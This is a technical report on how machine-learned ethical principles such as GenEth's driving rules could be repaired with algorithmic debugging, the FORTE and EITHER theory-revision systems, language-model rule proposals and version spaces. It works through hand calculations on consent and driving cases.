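In the simplest strategy, single stepping, the program starts at the bottom of the tree and asks whether each statement is true. A proof with 1,000 steps could require nearly 1,000 answers. In Shapiro's better strategy, divide-and-query, the program asks about a statement with about half of the remaining tree beneath it. If the statement is false, the program continues searching in that half; otherwise it discards that half and searches the rest. When the 1,000 steps form a single chain, ten questions are enough.

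Francel and Rugaber report Shapiro's general result that the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of procedure calls, which correspond to steps in the proof. (Caballero and colleagues give the bound as N log N, presumably by mistake, since asking about all N steps would take only N questions.) The result requires a limit on how many premises a clause can have. If a conclusion rests directly on 1,000 separate premises, no statement has half the proof tree beneath it, and each answer of "true" removes only one premise.

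Measured savings are smaller than the comparison between ten and 1,000 suggests. According to *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (2011), divide-and-query needs on average 2 to 36 per cent fewer questions than other strategies. The same paper shows that existing versions sometimes choose the wrong statement to ask about, and gives an algorithm that always makes the best choice.

For a moral theory with two or three levels, the difficulty of the questions would matter much more than their number. Caballero and colleagues treat debugging time as the time to build the tree plus the time to answer each question, and mention that the debugger for the programming language Mercury once asked a question more than 1,400 lines long. Maeji and Kanamori make the questions easier by grouping those about the same relation, so the programmer doesn't have to keep changing subject. An ethicist could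 similarly answer all the questions about consent before those about harm.

### Principles with only one level

Finding the false clause in a GenEth principle requires no tracing, because each proof has a single step, from comparisons such as "harm differential at least 1" to the conclusion that one action is preferable. The program can check the comparisons itself, and the ethicists have already judged the conclusion, so any clause that covers a negative case is false.

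Take the principle that GenEth had learned from the first four driving cases:

| Clause | Negative of Case 5: leave the reckless speeder alone (0, 0, 2, −4, 0) | Negative of Case 6: leave the driver alone with a person ahead (0, 0, 2, 0, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| lane ≥ 1 | Not covered | Not covered |
| collision ≥ 1 | Not covered | Not covered |
| lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3 | Covered | Covered |

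Both errors come from the long clause. GenEth's six-case principle leaves the lane and collision clauses unchanged. It replaces the long clause with a more specific version, with a higher bound on harm and a new bound on speed, and adds two clauses for taking control. A program that had located the fault could have reached the same principle by changing one clause and adding two. It could also have shown the ethicists which clause their new cases had refuted, with almost no extra computation.

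But a one-level principle has no intermediate concepts in which to locate a mistake. In practice, a person still uses some of these concepts when scoring the case. For example, whether a patient's signature shows respect for her autonomy is much the same question as whether she consented, and somebody has to answer it before the program receives any numbers.

Two hypothetical cases about disclosing a patient's records involve two duties, respect for autonomy and prevention of harm. In the first, the patient signs freely and disclosure does no harm. The differentials for disclosing are (2, 0), and the ethicists approve. GenEth would learn the clause "autonomy ≥ −1" from this case. In the second, the patient signs under threat and disclosure would do her slight harm. The person entering the case considers the signature but not the threat and scores disclosure (2, −1), while the ethicists say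 not to disclose. The clause covers this negative case, so the program treats the clause as false. Adding the condition "harm ≥ 0" to the clause excludes the case, and a new clause, "harm ≥ 1", covers the approved decision to withhold the records.

The revised principle fits both cases but is mistaken. The threat made disclosure wrong, yet the principle would now also forbid disclosure for a patient who freely accepts the same slight harm. GenEth's checks would not reveal the mistake at this point, because the two cases have different numbers and withholding does better on one duty. They would reveal it only if the ethicists later approved disclosure for a freely consenting patient whose case also scored (2, −1). With the two-level theory, the program could have asked about consent as soon as the first wrong verdict appeared.

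### When the ethicists cannot answer

Maeji and Kanamori note that Shapiro's method and its relatives assume an oracle that always answers correctly. Francel and Rugaber list the same assumption for their own debugger. Ethicists who agree about a whole case may not meet this standard for the concepts inside it. Most would probably agree that a doctor shouldn't disclose records if the patient said yes only because of a threat, while disagreeing about whether the patient "consented but not validly" or "did not consent". The Ethical Turing Test can't show how common this is, since its ethicists judged only complete dilemmas. Sometimes the concept will be easier to judge than the case, as when a hospital has a clear legal definition of consent but still faces a hard decision about disclosure.

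Programmers have a similar problem, which *The Prolog debugger and declarative programming* (2019) suggests may be the main reason these debuggers never caught on. The method assumes that the programmer knows exactly what every part of the program should do, which the paper calls unrealistic. For example, a program can sort a list by inserting each number into a list that is already sorted. The programmer never intended it to insert a number into an unsorted list, so there is no right answer about what should happen if it does. "Did she consent?" may also have no right answer for a threatened patient, if nothing had previously depended on the difference between consent and valid consent.

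Some debuggers therefore accept a third answer, "inadmissible", for a question that should never have come up. *A three-valued semantics for logic programmers* gives the example of merging two sorted lists. If both inputs are sorted and the output isn't, the merging code is wrong. If one input was unsorted, the error lies elsewhere. Caballero and colleagues explain that "no" sends the search beneath the current statement, while "inadmissible" sends it to whatever supplied the bad input. If applying a theory raised the question of whether a newborn had consented, "inadmissible" would be the better answer, because the fault is in the clause that made a newborn's consent relevant.

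"Don't know" is more damaging. Caballero and colleagues say that the search may then fail to identify the error, so debuggers return to such questions only if there is no other choice. The consent example has only one question, so "don't know" leaves both clauses under suspicion. *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?* (2019) addresses this problem for ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field. It distinguishes a full domain expert, who can classify every statement, from an oracle who can't classify some of them. The debugger keeps a list of possible faults and looks for questions that would eliminate at least one, whichever way a full expert answered.

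A program could use this idea to ask about another whole case instead of the concept. For example, it could ask whether a surgeon may operate on a patient who signed the consent form under threat. If not, the theory is wrong about surgery as well as disclosure, and a single fault in the consent clause would explain both errors. This isn't proof, since the disclosure and surgery clauses might each be missing the condition "and acted freely". However, adding the condition to both of those clauses gives the same verdicts on disclosure and surgery as adding it to the consent clause. If the ethicists disagree only about which repair is right, they disagree about the word "consent", and the difference will matter in practice when somebody adds another clause that uses the word.

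Direct judgements about concepts are still useful when ethicists can give them. Wogulis (1994), in *An approach to repairing and evaluating first-order theories containing multiple concepts*, found that examples of the final conclusion often allow many accurate repairs, some very different from one another. Examples of several concepts in the theory rule some of these out. He tested his program on theories including the "Moral Reasoner", a set of clauses linking several concepts, so work on repairing multi-level moral theories predates MedEthEx.

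A confident wrong answer is worse than "don't know", because the search still ends normally and names a clause. Suppose an ethicist calls a true intermediate conclusion false. The program moves down to it, finds that all its premises are true, and deletes a correct clause. The trace doesn't show the mistake. Caballero and colleagues were surprised that most of these debuggers have no way to undo an answer, so a user who notices an error has to restart the session. Freja, a debugger for a version of Haskell, accepts "maybe yes" and "maybe no". It treats them as ordinary answers at first, but can return to them if the search doesn't find the bug.

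Using a panel of ethicists adds another difficulty, even if each member is consistent. Suppose all three members accept that disclosure is permitted if the patient consented and nobody else would be harmed:

| Ethicist | Did the patient consent? | Would everyone else be unharmed? | Is disclosure permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

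If the program takes the majority answer to each question, it finds the premises true and the conclusion false, so it deletes a clause that all three accept. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The Andersons' rule of using only cases on which ethicists agree would prevent this only if the program also applied the rule to the intermediate questions, which would leave many more questions unanswered.

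Sometimes the verdict itself needs to change. Caballero and colleagues describe tutoring systems that reverse the method, starting with a correct program and using the questions to find which part of it a student has misunderstood. Likewise, an ethicist who has accepted each step of a proof might decide that the original verdict was mistaken, as Rawls's movement between principles and judgements would allow. Shapiro's system, however, treats every verdict as final and always changes the theory.

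*Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) uses a language model as the oracle in Shapiro's method, which it applies to programs for solving abstract puzzles. The model judges whether the intermediate steps of a formal proof are valid. People no longer have to answer the questions, and a model doesn't get tired even when a question is 1,400 lines long. A puzzle, though, has an intended rule that determines whether the model's answers are right. If ethicists have not settled what counts as consent, a model can still answer a question about it, but there may be no agreed standard for checking the answer.

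## Choosing and applying a repair

FORTE, Richards and Mooney's theory revision program, tries changes in different places, counts how many judged cases each would correct, and applies the one that corrects the most. Nobody has to identify the faulty clause. Ethicists would only have to judge whole cases, not whether a threatened patient "consented". But the program needs enough cases to distinguish a good repair from a bad one.

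### How FORTE picks a revision

Take the theory about medical records again, this time with its clause about surgery:

- Disclosure is permitted if the patient consented.
- Surgery is permitted if the patient consented.
- The patient consented if the patient signed the form.

Suppose the ethicists approve disclosure and surgery for patients who signed freely, but reject disclosure for one patient who signed under threat and surgery for another. The theory gets both rejected cases wrong.

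FORTE first tests the theory on every case and marks the places that may need to change, which Richards and Mooney call revision points. If the theory proves something false, FORTE marks every clause in the proof. Here the consent clause appears in both faulty proofs, and each of the other two clauses appears in one. A revision point's potential is the number of wrong cases that led FORTE to mark it, which is the most cases a change there could correct. The consent clause has a potential of 2, and the others each have a potential of 1.

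FORTE then works down the list from the highest potential. At each point it generates possible revisions and scores them by the net gain in correct answers over the whole training set. If the case descriptions record whether each patient acted freely, FORTE can add that condition to the consent clause. This corrects both cases and makes no others wrong, so it scores 2. The next point on the list has a potential of only 1, so no revision there can score higher, and FORTE stops searching and applies the revision. Then it tests the new theory and begins another round. If two revisions have the same score, it chooses the one that leaves the smaller theory.

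Shapiro's system would have needed an ethicist's answer about consent to find this clause. FORTE finds it because the surgery and disclosure cases both count against it. With the disclosure case alone, FORTE could add "acted freely" to either the consent clause or the disclosure clause. Both revisions would score 1 and produce theories of the same size, so the scoring would not favour either.

Marking is harder when the theory fails to prove something true, as with the patient who cannot write and agrees aloud before witnesses. FORTE marks the condition that failed, "signed the form", and also "the patient consented" in the disclosure clause, which failed as a result. It also marks conditions that succeeded but led to a later failure. Suppose a clause permits disclosure if some person is the patient's guardian and that person agreed. The theory identifies an uncle as the guardian, but he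 did not agree. The fault may lie in the condition about agreement or in the theory's definition of a guardian, so FORTE marks both.

Each round has to raise the number of correct cases, so the loop always ends. It may end too early, because FORTE chooses the best single revision available, and sometimes no single revision helps even though two together would. Researchers call this a local maximum. Richards and Mooney reduce the risk by scoring revisions on all the cases at once and by giving the program several kinds of revision to choose from.

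### Six ways to change a theory

Two of FORTE's operators specialise a theory and four generalise it. The first four are easy to show with single clauses:

| Operator | Clause before | Case it gets wrong | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete rule | Disclosure is permitted if a relative asks | A curious cousin gets the records | The clause is gone |
| Add condition | The patient consented if she signed | She signed under threat | She consented if she signed and acted freely |
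| Delete condition | The patient consented if she signed, acted freely and had a notary present | She signed freely with no notary present | She consented if she signed and acted freely |
| Add rule | The patient consented if she signed and acted freely | She cannot write, and agrees before witnesses | The old clause stays, and a new one says she consented if she agreed before witnesses and acted freely |

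If a new condition excludes some approved cases along with the rejected ones, FORTE keeps the narrower clause and makes another from the original. For example, "disclosure is permitted if a doctor asks" wrongly covers a doctor who is merely curious. Adding "and the doctor is treating the patient" excludes her, but also excludes a doctor tracing an outbreak. FORTE would then add a second version of the clause for doctors tracing outbreaks.

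Sometimes no single condition separates the approved cases from the rejected ones. Suppose that Ann may make decisions for Ben, but Carl may not. Courts have appointed both Ann and Carl as guardians, and a court oversees Ben's care. Neither fact alone distinguishes Ann from Carl, so the theory must require that the same court appointed the person and oversees Ben's care. FORTE finds such pairs of conditions by a method that Richards and Mooney call relational pathfinding. It follows known relations outward from Ann and from Ben until the two paths meet at the court.

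To add a rule, FORTE copies a clause that failed and removes the condition that blocked the approved case. It keeps any condition still needed to exclude rejected cases, which is why "acted freely" remains in the table. It then adds conditions until the copy covers no rejected cases. Unlike the Model Inference System, FORTE doesn't need a store of deleted clauses for this, so it can start from a handwritten theory.

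The last two operators come from inverse resolution, a technique that runs a step of logical proof backwards to find a missing premise. They reuse material already in the theory. Suppose it contains these clauses:

- Surgery is permitted if it is medically necessary and the patient consented.
- Surgery is permitted if it is medically necessary and the patient's guardian agreed.
- Disclosure is permitted if the patient consented.

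The ethicists approve disclosure for a patient whose guardian agreed, but the theory can't prove that the disclosure is permitted. The identification operator compares the two surgery clauses, which differ only in that one requires the patient's consent and the other a guardian's agreement. It replaces the second clause with "the patient consented if the patient's guardian agreed". The revised theory permits the same surgeries as before and now also permits the disclosure.

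Absorption works in the other direction. Suppose that, under the theory, disclosure is permitted if the patient signed and acted freely, and a patient has consented if she signed and acted freely or if her guardian agreed. The conditions for disclosure exactly match one definition of consent, so absorption replaces them with "the patient consented". Disclosure is then also permitted if the guardian agreed.

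Both operators can extend a moral concept further than anyone intended. If the theory also lets patients enter a drug trial when they have consented, the identification above allows guardians to enrol them. FORTE will detect a mistake there only if someone has judged a case about a trial. It also can't invent a concept, so if the theory and the case descriptions contain no notion of acting freely, none of the six operators will add one.

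### Rules that no case may overturn

Users can protect part of a theory from revision by placing it in what Richards and Mooney call the fundamental domain theory. They wanted to save time by leaving correct material alone, and to keep the definitions of a domain's basic relations fixed. The fundamental domain theory could also hold moral rules that no case is allowed to change.

Shielding a clause from revision protects permissions better than prohibitions. Suppose a hospital shields the clause "surgery is permitted if the patient is unconscious and will otherwise die". Changes to other clauses can't cancel what this clause proves. If ethicists later reject such an operation, no revision will fit their verdict, and FORTE will finish with that case still misclassified. This is the right result for a rule that no case may overturn, as long as somebody looks at the remaining error and asks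 whether the rule or the verdict should change.

A theory of this kind forbids an action only by failing to prove that it is permitted, so shielding one clause doesn't stop FORTE from adding another that permits disclosure under threat. FORTE's second optional module, the revision verifier, checks each proposed revision and can reject it. Richards and Mooney used it to reject equations whose physical units didn't match. A hospital could use it to reject any disclosure clause that lacks the condition "nobody threatened the patient", and could also shield the definition of a threat. No set of cases could then produce a theory that permits disclosure under threat. Anderson and Anderson describe nothing similar for GenEth, which may drop any clause when it rebuilds the principle.

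### Repairing the driving principle by hand

GenEth rebuilt the driving principle it had learned from four cases from scratch when Cases 5 and 6 were added. The repair below shows what FORTE's loop might have done instead. It was calculated by hand for this report, without running FORTE, whose method of picking conditions might have led to different bounds.

The four-case principle has three clauses:

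- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −3 (the autonomy clause)

The six positive cases and their negatives make twelve instances, and the principle classifies eight of them correctly. It fails to cover the positives of Cases 5 and 6, and its autonomy clause wrongly covers their negatives.

None of FORTE's operators changes a number. But adding a stricter condition makes the old one redundant, which has the same effect as raising a bound, so each bound can count as a condition. When several bounds would work, the calculation uses the lowest, as GenEth usually does.

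Potential doesn't help to rank the revision points here. The autonomy clause takes part in both faulty proofs, and both missed cases fail at the lane, collision and autonomy conditions, so every point has a potential of 2. These are the main options in the first round:

| Revision | What it corrects | What it spoils | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the autonomy clause | Negatives of 5 and 6 | Cases 1 and 3 | 0 |
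| Delete the condition autonomy ≥ −1 | Cases 5 and 6 | Negatives of 1 and 3 | 0 |
| Delete the condition lane ≥ 1 (or collision ≥ 1) | Cases 5 and 6 | Negatives of 1, 2, 3 and 4 | −2 |
| Add harm ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −3 to the autonomy clause | Negatives of 5 and 6 | Nothing | 2 |
| Add the clauses harm ≥ 1 and speed ≥ 3 | Cases 5 and 6 | Nothing | 2 |

(FORTE wouldn't actually propose either of the deleted conditions, because its operator for deleting conditions rejects any deletion that lets in a negative case.)

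The autonomy clause needs both new conditions because leaving the reckless speeder alone is worse only on speed, and leaving the driver alone with a person ahead is worse only on harm. The two missed cases also need separate clauses, because a single clause covering both would need bounds no higher than (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), which is exactly the negative of Case 1. The speeding clause has to start at 3 because slowing down the driver on the way to hospital has a speed differential of 2.

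The two successful revisions have equal scores, so FORTE would take the one that leaves the smaller theory. Tightening the autonomy clause leaves three clauses instead of five, so it goes first and brings the total to ten correct instances. The new clauses follow in the second round and bring it to twelve. The repaired principle reads:

- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed ≥ −3 and harm ≥ −1
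- harm ≥ 1
- speed ≥ 3

All twelve instances now come out right:

| Case | Clause that covers the positive | What keeps the negative out of the autonomy clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomy clause | Autonomy is −2 |
| 2 | lane ≥ 1 | Lane is −2 |
| 3 | Autonomy clause and harm ≥ 1 | Autonomy and harm are both −2 |
| 4 | collision ≥ 1 and harm ≥ 1 | Harm is −4 |
| 5 | speed ≥ 3 | Speed is −4 |
| 6 | harm ≥ 1 | Harm is −2 |

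The four short clauses also exclude every negative. Among the negatives, the lane, collision and harm differentials never exceed 0, and the speed differential never exceeds 2.

The tie-breaking rule also affects the speeding clause. To add a rule, FORTE can copy any of the clauses that failed. A copy of the lane clause loses its only condition and then gains "speed ≥ 3". A copy of the tightened autonomy clause loses its autonomy condition but keeps the others, which are still needed to exclude negatives. That copy needs only "speed ≥ 1", because the condition on harm already excludes the hospital case. The result is "lane ≥ −1, speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1", which is close to the speeding clause that GenEth learned. Both candidates fit the cases equally well, so FORTE would choose "speed ≥ 3" because it is shorter. That clause omits the condition on harm, which stops the car from slowing a driver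 down when somebody would come to harm. A preference for short clauses is usually harmless in logic programs, but moral rules often express exceptions as extra conditions, so this preference can remove an exception whenever no judged case depends on it.

The repair leaves two of the three old clauses unchanged, so anyone who had already approved those two could read only the rest. One of them is the collision clause, which also covers a swerve towards a pedestrian to save a parked van. The new harm clause makes the collision clause redundant for these six cases, but FORTE keeps it because deleting it wouldn't correct any of the cases.

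### EITHER and AUDREY

FORTE handles variables and relations between individuals, but GenEth's principles contain neither. *Changing the Rules* (Ourston and Mooney, 1990) introduced FORTE's predecessor, EITHER, which would be a better match for GenEth. EITHER revises variable-free theories, accepts numerical features directly, and doesn't use hill climbing.

Mooney and Ourston explain in *A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement* (1994) that EITHER tries the simplest repairs first. If the theory misses positive cases, EITHER looks for conditions to remove, and if the theory covers negative cases, it looks for rules to remove. It learns new rules or conditions only where a removal would cause new errors. For the driving principle, every useful removal causes new errors, so EITHER would also have to learn new conditions and rules.

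EITHER chooses which conditions to remove by comparing how many errors each option corrects with how many removals it requires. Suppose a theory of consent wrongly rejects ten patients. Removing the condition about a notary would correct six of these errors. Removing two other conditions together, that the patient signed in ink and during office hours, would correct eight. EITHER removes the notary condition first, because that corrects six errors per removal rather than four. It then moves on to the patients who are still wrongly rejected. This method doesn't always find the smallest set of removals, which could take far too long to compute, but Mooney and Ourston note that the set it finds is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

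EITHER is guaranteed to fit the training cases if they contain no errors. Richards and Mooney gave up this guarantee in FORTE because EITHER's method must find every way a missed case could have been proved, which they judged impractical for theories that include relations. An ethics board with a principle like GenEth's could therefore have the guarantee, but would lose it if its theory had clauses about one person's duties to another.

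EITHER revised two expert-written theories, one for recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene) and one for diagnosing soybean diseases. Mooney, in *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement*, reports that 100 training examples raised the accuracy of each by 30 percentage points. The promoter theory had 11 rules and recognised none of the promoters in the data, so its initial accuracy was 50 per cent, because half of the 106 examples were not promoters.

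Other systems did better than EITHER on promoters, partly because a promoter needs enough bonds of a certain kind but no particular ones, which ordinary clauses express badly. Some moral concepts may have the same form. If a refusal counts as autonomous when at least three of five signs are present, a theory written in ordinary clauses needs ten of them, one for each set of three. Mooney's group built a faster version of EITHER, called NEITHER, that can revise "at least three of these five" as a single rule. Another of their systems, RAPTURE, adjusts a degree of certainty attached to each rule. Anderson and Anderson suggest something similar for ethics, where the certainty of a clause would reflect how large a majority of ethicists supported the cases behind it.

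AUDREY, which appeared in the same year as the first paper on FORTE, identifies clauses to add, remove or generalise (Wogulis, 1991, *Revising Relational Domain Theories*). Richards and Mooney say that it first deletes clauses and then generalises assuming there is only one fault, which limits the repairs it can find. The driving principle would break that assumption, since Cases 5 and 6 need two separate new clauses. Wogulis and Pazzani (1993), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Theory Revision Systems*, tested a successor, Audrey II, and measured each revised theory's accuracy and its distance from the original.

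### What FORTE's experiments found

Richards and Mooney's main experiments used family relationships, a standard benchmark at the time. They invented a family of 86 people over five generations and tested twelve relationships, such as aunt and nephew. The data contained 744 true statements and 1,488 false ones. The correct theory had 15 clauses, which they damaged at random by adding, deleting and changing clauses, conditions and variables. They trained FORTE on a random selection of the statements and tested the revised theory on the rest.

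In the first experiment, five damaged theories averaged 3.6 errors each and 91.65 per cent accuracy before revision. A theory that proved nothing would have scored 67 per cent, because two thirds of the statements were false. At every size of training set, revising the damaged theories gave better results than starting from an empty theory.

The second experiment introduced two, four, six or eight errors into the theory, with 20 runs at each level. With 50 training examples, revision always beat fresh learning. With 100, it did better with up to six errors but worse with eight, when up to half of the clauses may have been wrong. So an old theory is worth keeping if it is fairly good or if there is little data for learning a new one.

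Machine ethics clearly meets only the second of these conditions. Judged dilemmas are scarce, which favours revision, but a principle learned from very few of them can be badly wrong. GenEth's first driving principle, "never take control", was wrong in four of the six cases. The principle learned from four cases is a more reasonable starting point, since only one of its three clauses covered a negative case. The comparison with FORTE's experiment is loose because Richards and Mooney damaged a correct theory at random, whereas an early moral principle is more likely to lack a whole consideration, as GenEth's omitted speed until the hospital case.

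FORTE got stuck at a local maximum in only 9 of more than 1,300 runs, and each time it still classified over 98 per cent of its training data correctly.

The researchers also asked undergraduates for their first attempts at three short programs, after the students had checked them on paper but before they had run them. This gave 23 different faulty programs, and FORTE corrected all of them:

| Task | Faulty programs | Training examples | Average time |
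|---|---|---|---|
| Find a path through a network | 4 | 121 | 87 seconds |
| Insert an item into a list | 9 | 35 | 82 seconds |
| Sort a list by merging | 10 | 60 | 199 seconds |

FORTE could also write all three programs from scratch with the same examples, so Richards and Mooney weren't surprised that it could correct them. They were more interested in how much of the students' work it kept. One student's path program shortened the route by a step at both ends at once, an unusual approach that misses routes with an even number of steps. FORTE deleted a clause that followed links backwards and added one for routes of two steps, but kept the student's approach. Learning from scratch would have produced the textbook version, which the student might have found harder to connect with the original mistake.

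A repaired program can produce correct output and still contain a wrong definition. FORTE repaired a program for reversing lists by adding a rule for joining two lists that works only if the second list has exactly one item. The output was correct because the reversing program never uses the rule with any other second list. Similarly, FORTE could learn a definition of consent that gets every one of its training cases about medical records right but could still fail when somebody reused it for surgery.

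### Language models that propose the repair

FORTE can build a revision only from the concepts in the theory and the case descriptions. A language model could suggest adding "and the patient acted freely" to a consent clause even if nobody had recorded that feature, though ethicists would then have to record it for the old cases. In several systems from 2025 and 2026, a language model proposes or revises logical rules, and a logic program checks the result.

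The model often receives simple feedback. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026), the prompt includes the logic solver's error message if a rule is badly written, or both the wrong answer and the right one if the rule runs but gives a wrong answer. *LLM+AL* (2025) repeats its revisions until the rules no longer contradict each other, then generates sample questions to check that the rules mean what they should. If it reaches its revision limit first, it keeps the rules it has and skips the sample questions.

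Models correct syntax errors in their programs much better than errors of meaning. When *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) let models revise their programs, syntax errors fell from 360 to 18, but the number of programs that ran and gave wrong answers rose slightly, probably because syntax errors had previously kept some of them from running. A well-formed moral rule with the wrong content is more dangerous than one with a syntax error, because nothing in the program's behaviour reveals the mistake.

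More detailed feedback helps a model revise its answers. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* compared ways of revising a first attempt at a puzzle. Gemini-3-Flash solved 34 per cent of the puzzles at the first attempt, 49 per cent when it could revise after seeing its wrong outputs, and 57 per cent when it also saw the formal proof behind each output.

The same experiments repeat FORTE's finding about starting points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 4 per cent of the puzzles at first and 5 per cent after revising its own programs. When it revised programs that Gemini-3-Pro had written, the figure rose from 28 to 43 per cent. The same model made the repairs in both cases, so the difference came from the quality of the first draft. The system also samples each repair at random, so two runs on the same cases can produce different rules, and an ethics board would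 need to know which set it was approving.

*Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) combines a language model with repair operators much like FORTE's. The model proposes a formula, and the program tests it on every labelled object. If the formula covers too much, the program looks for an extra condition to restrict it, and if it covers too little, the program looks for an alternative to add. The hand repair of the driving principle has the same two parts. The next prompt includes the best formula so far and its remaining errors. In all nine comparisons, this method solved more problems than asking the model repeatedly, by 6 to 25 percentage points. The symbolic repairs reduced the errors in at least 83 per cent of faulty proposals but removed every error in no more than 8 per cent, so they helped mainly by giving the next round a better starting formula.

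Fitting the examples was much easier than finding the rule behind them. On Batzoglou's 64 hardest problems, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended with a formula that fitted every training example in 89 per cent of problems. Only 33 per cent of its final formulas were also right about every new example. Models often wrote long formulas that dealt with the training examples one group at a time. An ethical principle written like that would match every verdict the ethicists had given but provide almost no reliable guidance on the next case. Formulas no longer than the true rule were always right on the new examples, but nobody knows how long a true ethical principle would be.

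The familiar words in a moral theory are another difficulty, because a model that reads "consented" and "threatened" may propose a sensible condition based on what it has read about medical ethics, whether or not the judged cases support it. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, describe a way to check for this. They hid the meaning of the names in their learning problems, so that the models had only the structure. The models still solved every problem, but needed between 1.36 and 1.67 times as many rounds. An ethics board could run the same test on a proposed repair. If the model finds the condition only when it can read the word "threatened", the condition may still be a good one, but it comes from the model's general knowledge and not from the ethicists' verdicts.

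A repair also depends on the description of the case. In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), models extracted facts from images and proposed rules about them, and inductive logic programming corrected the results. Most of the models' mistakes were missing or superfluous facts, and these led to much worse rules. A person or a model makes the same kind of mistake by recording a patient's signature but not the threat that compelled it.

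## Keeping every rule that fits the cases

When two speeding clauses fit the same driving cases, FORTE takes the shorter one, although the ethicists' verdicts fit both equally well. Mitchell's candidate elimination keeps both. It maintains a version space, the set of all rules in a chosen language that fit every case judged so far, and never has to undo a choice. If the remaining rules give different verdicts on a new case, the earlier verdicts don't determine the right one. GenEth keeps only one rule, so it can't detect this.

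The calculations below are original. They use numbers that the Andersons published, but neither they nor Mitchell reported the results.

### Two boundaries

A version space can be very large, so candidate elimination stores only its edges. One boundary, S, holds the most specific rules that fit the cases, and the other, G, holds the most general. VanLehn and Ball (1987), in *A Version Space Approach to Learning Context-Free Grammars*, cite Mitchell's proof that this is enough: a rule belongs to the version space exactly when it is at least as general as some rule in S and at least as specific as some rule in G. (The proof rules out infinite chains of ever more general or ever more specific rules, which can't occur on a finite scale of whole numbers.)

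Each judged case moves the boundaries:

- For a positive case, the program drops any rule in G that doesn't cover it, and generalises the rules in S just enough to cover it.
- For a negative case, the program drops any rule in S that covers it, and specialises the rules in G just enough to exclude it.

This example uses single-clause rules over the three duties GenEth had when it learned Case 1: collision, lane-keeping and autonomy. The differentials and bounds run from −2 to 2. At the start, G contains the clause (−2, −2, −2), which covers everything, and S contains a rule that covers nothing.

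The positive case is (0, 0, 2), the driver who steers round an obstacle into a clear lane. S becomes the clause (0, 0, 2), which covers this case and any pair at least as strong on every duty. The negative case is (0, 0, −2), so one of G's bounds must rise to exclude it. A bound of 1 on collision or lane-keeping would exclude the positive case too. The autonomy bound therefore rises to −1, and G becomes (−2, −2, −1).

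The version space now contains 36 rules, because the collision and lane bounds can each be −2, −1 or 0, and the autonomy bound can be −1, 0, 1 or 2. GenEth returns the most general of them, "autonomy ≥ −1". The most specific rule, which also fits the one verdict, would leave the driver alone only if this gained the full 2 on autonomy and lost nothing on the other two duties.

G can also contain several clauses. If the hospital run were the only judged case, the most general clauses over all five duties would be "autonomy ≥ −1" and "harm ≥ −1". Either respect for the driver or the passenger's safety could explain why the ethicists said to leave the driver alone. Case 1 rules out the safety explanation, at least for single-clause rules, because the ethicists gave the same answer there even though nobody was in danger.

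VanLehn and Ball describe a test that sorts a new case into one of three classes. Every surviving rule covers the case if every rule in S does, and none covers it if no rule in G does. Otherwise, some surviving rules cover the case and others don't, and only cases of this third kind are worth submitting to an expensive teacher. VanLehn and Ball give a gene sequencer and a proton collider as examples of expensive teachers, and a panel of ethicists would be another.

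A good question divides the surviving rules evenly. Suppose one action is 1 worse than another on collision, equal on lane-keeping and 1 better on autonomy. Of the 36 rules, 18 cover this pair, so a label for the pair alone would eliminate half of them. An ethical verdict eliminates more because it also labels the pair with the actions swapped. If the ethicists prefer the first action, 12 rules survive, and if they prefer the second, 3 survive. The other 21 are eliminated either way because they cover both orders of the pair or neither, and so don't rank one action above the other.

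### When no rule is left

In Case 2 the driver drifts in and out of lane, and the approved differentials are (0, 2, −2). The clause in G requires an autonomy differential of at least −1, so it doesn't cover the case, which leaves G empty. Starting from S leads to the same result, because a clause that covers both approved cases needs bounds no higher than (0, 0, −2), and any such clause also covers the negative of Case 1. The two ordinary verdicts therefore eliminate all 36 rules.

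An empty version space can mean that the ethicists made a mistake, that somebody scored a duty wrongly or left out a feature, or that the language is too limited to express the right rule. Here the cause is the language, since a two-clause rule fits both verdicts. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, propose extending the language automatically in such cases, using several sources of knowledge to recommend plausible extensions. GenEth always extends it by adding another clause. It would do this even if the real problem were a wrongly scored case, and the new clause would then preserve the error.

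A single unexpected example can easily leave a version space with no rules. The textbook section *7.8 Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* illustrates this with a program that predicts which articles somebody will read. To avoid this problem, Hirsh, in *Incremental Version-Space Merging*, dropped the requirement that every rule in the space agree strictly with the data. In his method, each piece of information defines a set of acceptable rules, and the program learns by intersecting these sets. The method works with any set that can be described by its most specific and most general members. Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, used it for ambiguous data, inconsistent data and background theories.

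All of these arise in ethics. If an ethicist isn't sure whether the danger to a pedestrian should count as 1 or 2, the program could accept any rule that fits either score. An ethics board could also contribute a restriction without judging a case. Suppose it requires the collision bound to be at least −1, so that no gain on another duty can justify a much worse collision. Of the 36 rules that fit Case 1, 24 also meet this restriction, and the most general of them is (−1, −2, −1). GenEth accepts only judged cases, so a board using it would have to think of a case that forces the bound up.

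### How large the boundaries get

Storing only the edges doesn't help much if the edges are huge. Haussler (1989), in *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains*, restates his earlier result that for rules made of a single clause, G can grow exponentially with the number of examples if there are many attributes. S, however, never contains more than one rule.

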